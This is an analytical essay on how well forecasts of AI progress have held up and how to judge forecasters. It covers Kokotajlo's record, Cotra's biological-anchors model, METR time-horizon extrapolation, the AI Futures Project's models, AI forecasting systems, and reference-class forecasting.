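If 1,000 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, and about 11 people should get nine or more. Anyone who looked only at the top scorer would take that person for an extraordinary forecaster, but the same person should expect to get only five of the next ten questions right.

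Whether luck could explain Kokotajlo's 2021 record depends on how hard his predictions were. If each of the 35 had been a coin toss, 37% of people would have got at least 19 right. But some were much harder to guess than a coin toss, such as the computing power of a training run three years later. If a guesser had only a one-in-five chance of getting each prediction right, they would get at least 19 right about once in 130,000 attempts, and luck would be a poor explanation even among thousands of forecasters. Both calculations assume that the predictions were independent, which they were not, and the only evidence of their difficulty is one reader's ratings in hindsight.

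Forecasts made after a forecaster has attracted attention are a better test, because any luck that helped attract it cannot carry over to them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 post, so people had already singled him out when he helped to write *AI 2027*. The scenario was somewhat too fast on most measures and too slow on revenue. That is a respectable second result, since the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, forecasting at about the same time, expected only half the revenue that the leading companies went on to earn.

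### Money, causes and inside knowledge

Company leaders gain from predicting fast progress, because such predictions attract investors, customers and staff. Other forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants governments to slow AI development, and its case is more urgent if superintelligence is close. A professional sceptic's reputation suffers if AI succeeds.

Company leaders also know things that others don't. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind made a remark about a Millennium Prize problem that was a better guide than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. A vested interest that always biases forecasts in the same direction is easier to correct for than ignorance, and Todd's rule is one attempt to do so.

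Amodei was close on his own company, whose tools and plans he knew, and far off on others, which suggests that his inside knowledge helped. He also had some control over the result at Anthropic. Redwood Research notes that engineers there may use AI as much as possible to learn how to use it and to test the product, which would raise the share of code AI writes without saving much work. A leader's forecast therefore deserves more weight when it concerns what that company will build in the next year than when it concerns how quickly other companies will change.

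### What a fair register would need

Several people now keep public lists of AI predictions. Unlike most, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) publishes its grading rules and a dated history for each entry. In September 2026 it counted one success among five settled predictions, and marked Amodei, Altman and Musk as having missed. But it deliberately records the "loudest" predictions, so this success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. A fair register would first choose a mix of cautious and bold people, then record every dated prediction they made in, say, a year of interviews.

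A fair track record would also need to test what the person actually said. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as wrong because the number of radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice, but it does not show whether the software was better than radiologists at reading scans.

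The AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 predictions in mid-August 2026 and 11 three weeks later. There may be a good reason, but a forecast register should keep its entries, and its owner should explain any removal. Otherwise, readers can't rule out that the owner is removing awkward predictions.

Scoring forecasts against a single deadline can also favor the less accurate forecaster. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. jessicata correctly marked this as false, and its Brier score is 0.36. Someone who gave it a 1% chance and expected a solution in 2054 would score 0.0001, which is nearly perfect. The solution came in September 2026, so McLau was about nine months early, while the other forecaster would have been 28 years late. A register of both forecasters' probabilities for a solution by 2025, 2027, 2030 and 2040 would have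 shown the difference.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026, which she published in January on Planned Obsolescence, come close to what such a register would need. For four of the five measured quantities, she gave a median with 20th and 80th percentiles. For example, she expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $110 billion in December, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. She also named five tasks that AI would probably learn to do during the year and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. Even these were hard to judge. One of the unlikely tasks was writing a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal or conference would publish, and when Cotra scored it in the summer, she found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed.

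Cotra may also have scored one forecast too soon. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon at 50% success by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, she decided in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, very close to her original forecast.

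## Do formal models and trend lines forecast AI better than judgement?

Formal models have not clearly beaten judgement at forecasting AI, much as Jørgensen found for software projects. Simple trend lines have done well a few months to a year ahead. Over longer periods the models have made larger errors, often because somebody had to guess an input.

Most of these models forecast milestones that haven't arrived, so nobody can score their dates yet. But some of their inputs, such as forecasts of how fast computing power will grow, can be checked within a few years. Rerunning the model with the true figure then shows how much any error changed the predicted date.

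### Biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Her model estimates how much computation is needed to train such a system, then finds the year a developer could afford it.

The first input is the computation required to train human-level AI, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how much human-level AI would take, so Cotra made five guesses based on biology and took a weighted average. Some started from the computing power of the human brain. The largest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was based on all the calculations done by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history.

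The other three inputs are the price of computing, the amount developers will spend, and algorithmic progress, which lets them get the same result from less computation. Multiplying the yearly growth from all three gives the growth in "effective compute". If that growth is constant,

years to wait = log(FLOP required ÷ FLOP available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's model gave a median date of about 2053. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared its inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra's estimates of spending and prices were close, but she had put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, and it was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, the model expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

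A simplified sum shows how much the one input mattered. Suppose human-level AI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as GPT-3. At 3.6-fold growth the wait is 21.6 years. Changing only algorithmic progress, from 30% to 200%, raises growth to 8.3-fold and cuts the wait to 13 years. Correcting everything else as well takes off little more than another year. (Cotra's median was later than this sum gives, partly because she also put weight on much larger requirements.)

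The 30% came mainly from one study of six image-recognition programs. The study found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, a rate of progress of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. She also warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Later work found that the apparent pace varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the 2012 program was an easy target. Using the study's own 68% in the sum above would still have given a wait of 18 years, so the narrow evidence contributed more to the error than Cotra's adjustment did.

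The model was also overconfident, assigning less than a 10% probability to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected that it used fixed numbers for price trends and algorithmic progress instead of ranges.

AI researchers' judgement looks no better than Cotra's model. Those surveyed in 2022 put machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people at 2060, seven years after the model's median. The survey and the model define their milestones differently, and neither milestone has been reached. Cotra's personal forecast had moved to 2040 by 2022. If human-level AI comes in the 2030s, her personal forecast will have been the closest of the three and the survey's the furthest off.

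### What it took to reach 2030

Alexander reports that a successor to Cotra's model gives a date of 2030 when fed Epoch AI's numbers, in line with current opinion. The recalculation he relies on is less flattering to the method. The successor, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, adds a feedback loop in which AI that can do some research speeds up the rest. John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, reran it with different inputs:

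| Inputs changed | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth in computing and algorithms, as measured | Late 2034 |
| Share of AI research that AI can already do, as judged | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, as the mean of an aggressive (2026), a central (2027–28) and a conservative (2035) scenario | 2030 |

The measurements alone brought the forecast forward by five or six years. To reach 2030, Crox also had to decide how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could automate. He chose 2.5%, thought anything from 1% to 10% reasonable, and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in evidence. That choice cut the estimated computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. The model's forecast therefore matches current opinion partly because current opinion was one of its inputs.

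A commenter at Astral Codex Ten raised a related suspicion about the original, that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have unintentionally changed some other input so that the date still looked respectable. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study of algorithmic progress and so had little freedom. The commenter answered that she did have freedom, because her later move to 2040 rested on about five changes, none of them a simple increase in that parameter. Neither can prove the point, but the possibility qualifies Boehm's argument that a model exposes any tampering, since readers see only the inputs a modeller published, not those tried first.

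*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a forum post, argues that the whole method is at fault. Multiplying rough guesses works well if each is off by a factor of about two, because some errors cancel, and the product of five such guesses will typically be off by less than a factor of five. It fails if one of the guesses has no connection to the truth. The post's example is the evolutionary anchor, over 90% of which comes from the brains of nematode worms. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one, the human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the forecast date.

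The measurements so far support Alexander's view, since faster growth explains a large part of the revision. But they cover only the growth rates. Nobody has measured how much computation human-level AI requires, and five guesses centred on the human brain are not evidence that the brain is the right basis for estimating it.

### Extending METR's trend line

Time-horizon extrapolation needs fewer guesses. METR plots each model's time horizon at 50% success against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025, time horizons grew close to exponentially, doubling about every seven months.

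Take a starting horizon of one hour, roughly the best in March 2025, and a target of 160 hours, or four working weeks. That is a 160-fold increase:

log₂(160) ≈ 7.3 doublings

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, reaching month-long tasks would take about 51 months, until mid-2029. If it doubles every 3.6 months, that would take about 26 months, until May 2027. METR's original extrapolation put month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031, according to the summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

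*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, and puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. The seven-month trend would have given about 7 hours by that date and would not have reached 27 until December 2027. It predicted a wait of 33 months for a rise that took 20, an error of about two-thirds. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to a harder set of tasks. From 27 hours, the 160-hour target is 2.6 doublings away, which would take about nine months at the new pace and 18 at the old.

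Someone extending a trend still has to decide where it starts. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave three doubling times for three stretches of the same history. The best model in its table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Extending that by one year gives very different results:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
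|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | About 90 hours |

The reported 27 hours falls between the first two. The forecast based on the most recent data, which a forecaster alert to change might have preferred, was the least accurate.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from about 3 to 12 hours. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, only five had been timed with people. Changing the mix of tasks cut one GPT-4 model's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 look steeper.

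*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about the January figures, argued that the fast pace would probably end in 2026 or 2027, because developers were rapidly increasing the share of computing they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep doing so once the share was large. The slowdown hadn't shown up by November, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

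### Trend lines against people

On a few targets, somebody gave a judgement that can be set beside the trend. (For the last row, the trend assumes that horizons at 80% success grow as fast as those at 50%.)

| Target | Trend line | Judgement | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in August 2025, 50% success | 1.6 hours | 8 hours, if progress was very fast | 2.3 hours |
| Horizon at end of 2026, 50% success | Just under 20 hours | 24 hours, later over 100 | Up to 27 hours by November |
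| Horizon at end of 2026, 80% success | 3.7 or 5.8 hours | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 6 hours (Todd) | 3.1 hours by May |

The 8-hour figure comes from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and were about to finish much larger training runs. Both happened, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

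Both judgements in the second row are Cotra's. In January 2026 she forecast 24 hours, raising the long-run trend slightly because the pace might have picked up. A few weeks later, after one strong result, she guessed over 100 hours. The small adjustment was more accurate than the trend, but the large one now looks too high by a factor of nearly four, though she had doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long.

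In the first two rows, the trend line was off by a factor of about 1.4 each time, while the judgements were off by factors of 1.1 to nearly 4. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the results of the 2022 tournament, where the average participant didn't beat trend extrapolation. A planner could reasonably start from the trend and ask for good reasons before moving far from it.

The third row is still unresolved. It shows that people can extrapolate too, since the LEAP experts' median is close to the old trend and Todd's is close to the newer one. In such cases, people disagree about which trend to extend.

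### What the line measures

A trend can continue and still measure less than people assume. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models directly on such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of METR's newer tests, which call for more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

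Naam estimates the gap using work that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. He extends METR's scale with a general index of AI ability to derive a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon at Google, which is about 9 minutes.

A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings. If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, they would lag by about 25 months, and Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly. But the 26.7 hours looks too high, because METR's best measured figure in November was about the same at 50% success, an easier standard. Using Todd's 6 hours instead reduces the gap to 30-fold and the lag to about 18 months. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would have lowered the real-work figures. Even so,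 a lag of a year or more would matter to anyone planning for effects on jobs.

### The AI Futures Project's first model

The AI Futures Project's models extend the trend and also let AI speed up its own development. The version published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which AI could take over an AI company's coding. Lifland chose ten years of work, and a co-author chose a month and a half. For the shape of the trend, each gave about a 40% chance to a constant doubling time and about 40% to doubling times that keep getting shorter. The model then moved the dates earlier to account for AI's help with research. Running it many times with inputs drawn from ranges produced a distribution of dates.

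A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through the code and published a long critique that summer. The main complaint was about the shape of the trend. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then even an infinite number of doublings takes only

6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

so AI reaches any horizon at all, however long, within five years. With a start of 15 minutes, and before any allowance for AI's help, the waits are:

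| | 250-hour tasks (1.5 months of work) | 20,000-hour tasks (ten years of work) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 6 months | 60 months | 98 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 39 months | 49 months |

The choice between the two targets moves the forecast by more than three years if the doubling time stays constant, but by ten months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which the data were not enough to determine. The critic drew two accelerating curves that both fitted METR's points closely. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a few months of work.

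The critic also objected that the model treated the 15-minute start as exact, despite METR's wide error bars, and that the authors had done little to check the model against past data. Lifland read the critique before publication, agreed with some of it and changed the model and its description, but disagreed about method. The critic thought most of the objections still stood. Another defence was that the model was meant to set out its authors' beliefs so that others could examine them. That is a fair use for a model, but it gives readers who don't share those beliefs no independent reason to accept the date.

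By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had conceded much of the point about the trend's shape. They wrote that one of the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method is that people strongly disagree about how far the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different forecasts.

### Later versions of the model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The forecast still depended heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. One forum reader set it to constant doubling and got a forecast of 2042.

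In August 2026 the authors added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They assume that the uplift above 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

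METR's trial suggested a present uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4. The formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4. Staff surveys also implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

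Forecasts from uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the inputs for each. Although their overall medians for automated coding draw on the same model, they were more than two years apart, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was 2030, while Lifland's was 2070.

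The model failed a test three months later, when METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version had given that less than a 4% chance. The December model had moved its dates later largely by assuming smaller speed-ups, so if METR's estimate is right, that revision went in the wrong direction.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several simpler methods for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI ones:

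| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of the full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They could not confidently explain why their model had been wrong. The full model's date is also the earliest in the table, so its more detailed account of AI research did not make the forecast more cautious.

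Much of this depends on one estimate that few people can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The figure of 1.7 also depends on METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's central estimate of twice the historical rate gives 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7, and applying it to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4.

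Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, raises a different doubt in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research. The model gets from there to AI that beats experts at almost everything by assuming that the remaining steps are more AI research. People with longer timelines think AI will instead have to wait for data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence on whether it will.

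### Can AI forecast AI?

AI systems can now make forecasts too. They don't fit clearly into Jørgensen's distinction, because a computer produces the number but doesn't apply a fixed formula to the evidence. On general questions, they match or nearly match very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

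If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the other two companies' systems. The test therefore can't distinguish these systems from the superforecasters, but that doesn't prove they are equally accurate. The comparison also relies on answers the superforecasters gave in 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the different questions that AI systems face now. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

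Good Judgment had complained about the ageing baseline before the July results. It also objected that many questions concerned data such as share prices, where computers have an advantage, and that with a new batch of systems every two weeks, one would eventually win by luck. The July results weaken the objection about data, because Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-platform questions, which require more judgement.

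AI systems have done worse at conditional forecasts, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute found a significant drop in accuracy on these about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still worse than the best superforecasters. Many AI timelines are conditional, including the AI Futures Project's, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

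Alexander also says that AI progress is an exception to the systems' success, and that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.

Some experts told Alexander that they saw no problem. They have a point, because a forecaster who correctly gives 5% to each of 20 events should expect one of them to happen. But surveys and panels of human forecasters contain many other underestimates, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the human error. The 5% is the only figure Alexander gives for AI systems, and their general accuracy is weak evidence of how well they forecast AI, because ForecastBench generates many of its questions from records of conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, where past rates are often a good guide.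 The same systems could answer a regular set of questions about benchmark scores and time horizons, most of which would resolve within a year.

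## What can a track record show about an event that happens only once?

A good record on AI benchmarks is fair evidence that a forecaster will do well on similar benchmarks, but only weak evidence that they can predict the date of human-level AI. Benchmark results are so closely linked that several correct forecasts may provide little more evidence than one, and nobody knows how much skill at forecasting benchmarks helps in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

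A company can compare a software estimator's figures with how much work dozens of largely unrelated jobs took. Human-level AI, by contrast, will arrive for the first time only once. Its arrival will show whose forecast was closest, but by then planners will have made most of the decisions that depended on the date.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of how likely that outcome was. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, in which researchers can replay the same position as often as they like. If an empire falls in 30 of 100 replays, a forecast of 30% was about right. Forecasts about the development of AI can't be checked this way because it can't be replayed.

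### What four surprises are worth

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave each of the four AI outcomes a higher probability than superforecasters did. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each outcome favours the experts. Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the ratios are 2.30 for MATH, 3.47 for MMLU, 2.16 for QuALITY and 3.74 for the Olympiad gold medal.

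If the four outcomes were independent, a planner could multiply the ratios:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

If the four outcomes were independent, someone who began with even odds on which group had the better-founded numbers would end at 65 to 1 in favour of the AI experts. The outcomes were far from independent, because better language models produced all four, and a forecaster who foresaw that development would have done well on every question. If the four results count as a single event, the evidence is only as strong as one typical ratio, and the odds would be about 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the four ratios.

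The truth probably lies between these extremes. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. For n questions with an average correlation of ρ between them, the number of independent questions they are worth is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With four questions and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6 questions. Raising the typical ratio to that power gives 2.8¹·⁶, or odds of about 5 to 1. The result is rough because the formula was designed for averages and nobody has measured the correlation between these questions. The table shows how much the odds depend on that correlation.

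| Correlation | Four questions are worth | Odds for the AI experts | Most that any number of such questions could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 to 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 to 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 1 |

Adding more questions of the same kind helps little. Four questions with a correlation of 0.2 between them provide more information than a thousand with a correlation of 0.5. An organiser who wants to know which forecasters understand AI should therefore ask about chip production, company revenue, robot sales and laboratory results as well as test scores.

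The same formula applies to people. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as informative as the average of two independent forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI forecasters and laboratories share social circles and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Agreement among forecasters who read one another's work is therefore weaker evidence for a planner than agreement among independent forecasters.

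### From test scores to human-level AI

Odds of 5 to 1 mean a probability of about 83% that the AI experts are the better forecasters of benchmarks. A planner who cares about human-level AI needs another number, which is the chance that the better forecasters of benchmarks are also the better forecasters of that date. Nobody has measured it. If skill on benchmarks were no guide at all, the chance would be 50%. Suppose it is 60%. The probability that the AI experts have the better date is then

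0.83 × 0.60 + 0.17 × 0.40 ≈ 57%

If the four questions had been fully independent, the planner would have been almost certain about the benchmarks, but the final probability would still have been only about 60%. More benchmark questions can add very little because the final probability is limited by the link between benchmarks and the date. There are several reasons to think this link is weak. One is that the tournament found no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk.

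A benchmark may not measure the ability people care about. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the test in training. A forecaster who predicted GPT-4's score would still deserve full credit, but the score would be a weaker measure of what the model could do. Sarma and colleagues also note that a system better than people in 80% of subjects could be very close to human-level AI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

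Skill at forecasting months ahead may also not extend to decades. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that people who make short-range forecasts learn to expect little change, which is usually right for next month but may be badly wrong for the next 20 years. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 2% every year, and one forecaster says 2% each year while another says 0%. A ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing no pandemic, in which case the forecaster who said 0% scores better. A planner choosing by track record would therefore usually pick the one who underestimated the risk.

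Long-range records are rare. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that vague wording makes many old forecasts hard to score. One exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage.

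This study is the best evidence that a short-range record can help planners who need long-range forecasts. It suggests checking whether experts beat generalists on near-term questions about a subject before trusting them on distant ones. Experts did beat generalists on AI benchmarks. But the study covered quantities that rarely change, which is almost the opposite of AI. Sempere reports that the 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07. If 7.5% of the events happened, someone who forecast 7.5% every time would have had about the same score.

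The specialists' advantage also depended on which events happened to occur. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the results as if some events had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and there would have been no lead if a nuclear war had occurred before then.

Trends can also break. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Until a trend breaks, a forecaster who always extends it will have an excellent record and one who predicts a break every year will have a poor one, but neither record shows whether the forecaster can tell when the break will come.

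Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became a target for the industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI forecasts could also help bring about what they predict by attracting money. But if a government read that human-level AI was two years away and slowed its development, the forecast would miss. A planner who later consulted the record would count it as an error, even though it was a useful warning and might have been right about what would have happened without the slowdown.

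### The outside view

Since human-level AI has no record of its own, a planner might look at how similar projects turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the outside view. With the inside view, which comes more naturally, the planner starts from the details of the case and imagines how events will unfold.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known how similar teams had fared all along, but had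 still given an optimistic estimate like everyone else.

Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure with three steps. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and then decides where the new project belongs in that distribution. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that in the last step people usually place their own project too far from the average. One way to correct this is

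adjusted estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and the actual results, and the formula assumes the two are about equally spread out. If the class average is 8.5 years, a team's own estimate is 2 years and r is 0.2, the adjusted estimate is 7.2 years. For human-level AI nobody can calculate r, because there are no past arrivals to compare with the estimates.

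The method suits public works, where planners repeatedly make the same mistake. Flyvbjerg found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. A planner can therefore correct a new estimate without knowing what will go wrong. According to figures in *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a railway estimated at $1 billion needs a budget of $1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within it, and $1.68 billion to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%.

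### Projects that only seemed unique

The obvious reply is that AI is unlike anything before it. Managers often make this claim about much more ordinary projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point went with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun. The projects rated 10 had an estimated 37% chance of an overrun of at least 76%, compared with 1% for those rated 1. (The coefficients they publish give about 30% for the first figure.)

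The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or more, and found one for each. For example, five were projects to help banks comply with new regulations. Each of those banks had done similar work before, and its competitors were doing the same work at the same time.

The study has some limits. The managers rated their projects after they had ended, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues can't rule this out statistically, though they think earlier psychological research makes it less likely. Only 34 of the 365 organisations they contacted had suitable data and agreed to share it. The uniqueness ratings also had no detectable relationship with delays, which matter more than costs for a comparison with AI timelines.

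Even when an event has precedents, they may not help forecasters predict its timing. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that even the Apollo programme was not truly unique, since NASA's leaders said that earlier spaceflights had already supplied the basic knowledge and technology. They apply the same reasoning to text messaging, which followed the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine. Its inventors might have learned from those precedents to expect slow growth and then fast growth, but not when the fast growth would begin.

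Flyvbjerg's main argument is also about projects that are new to one place. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) quotes the American Planning Association's advice to use reference class forecasting for stadiums, museums and other "local one-off projects". A city's first stadium has hundreds of precedents in other cities, but human-level AI would be new everywhere. Flyvbjerg accepted in 2006 that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past.

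### Which class does AI belong to?

Even people who accept the outside view disagree about which outside view to take. Some compare advanced AI with electricity, and others with the arrival of a new species or with earlier AI milestones. Suppose a forecaster says that human-level AI is ten years away, and a planner wants to correct this by looking at earlier forecasts:

| Earlier forecasts | Actual wait as a multiple of forecast wait | Ten years becomes |
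|---|---|---|
| Effort needed for software projects | About 1.3 | 13 years |
| Simon and Newell on computer chess | Nearly 4 | Nearly 40 years |
| The *AI 2027* scenario, as its authors graded it in August 2026 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 11 to 14 years |
| AI researchers on solving a famous open problem | 0.06 | 7 months |

The software figure measures effort, so it applies only roughly to waiting times. Two of the other rows describe single events chosen because they are extreme, and no careful forecaster would rely on either alone. But a planner who already believed in short or long timelines could find a respectable-looking precedent for them. The method therefore still requires judgement, but in choosing the class instead of the date.

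Choosing a reference class is hard even for construction projects. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference-class forecasting and found that a broad class contains projects too different to compare, while a narrow one contains too few to be reliable. They report generally positive but mixed results for the method. In one comparison, it outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects were very similar to the new one. A long study of a large Danish public project found no improvement in the project's cost estimates.

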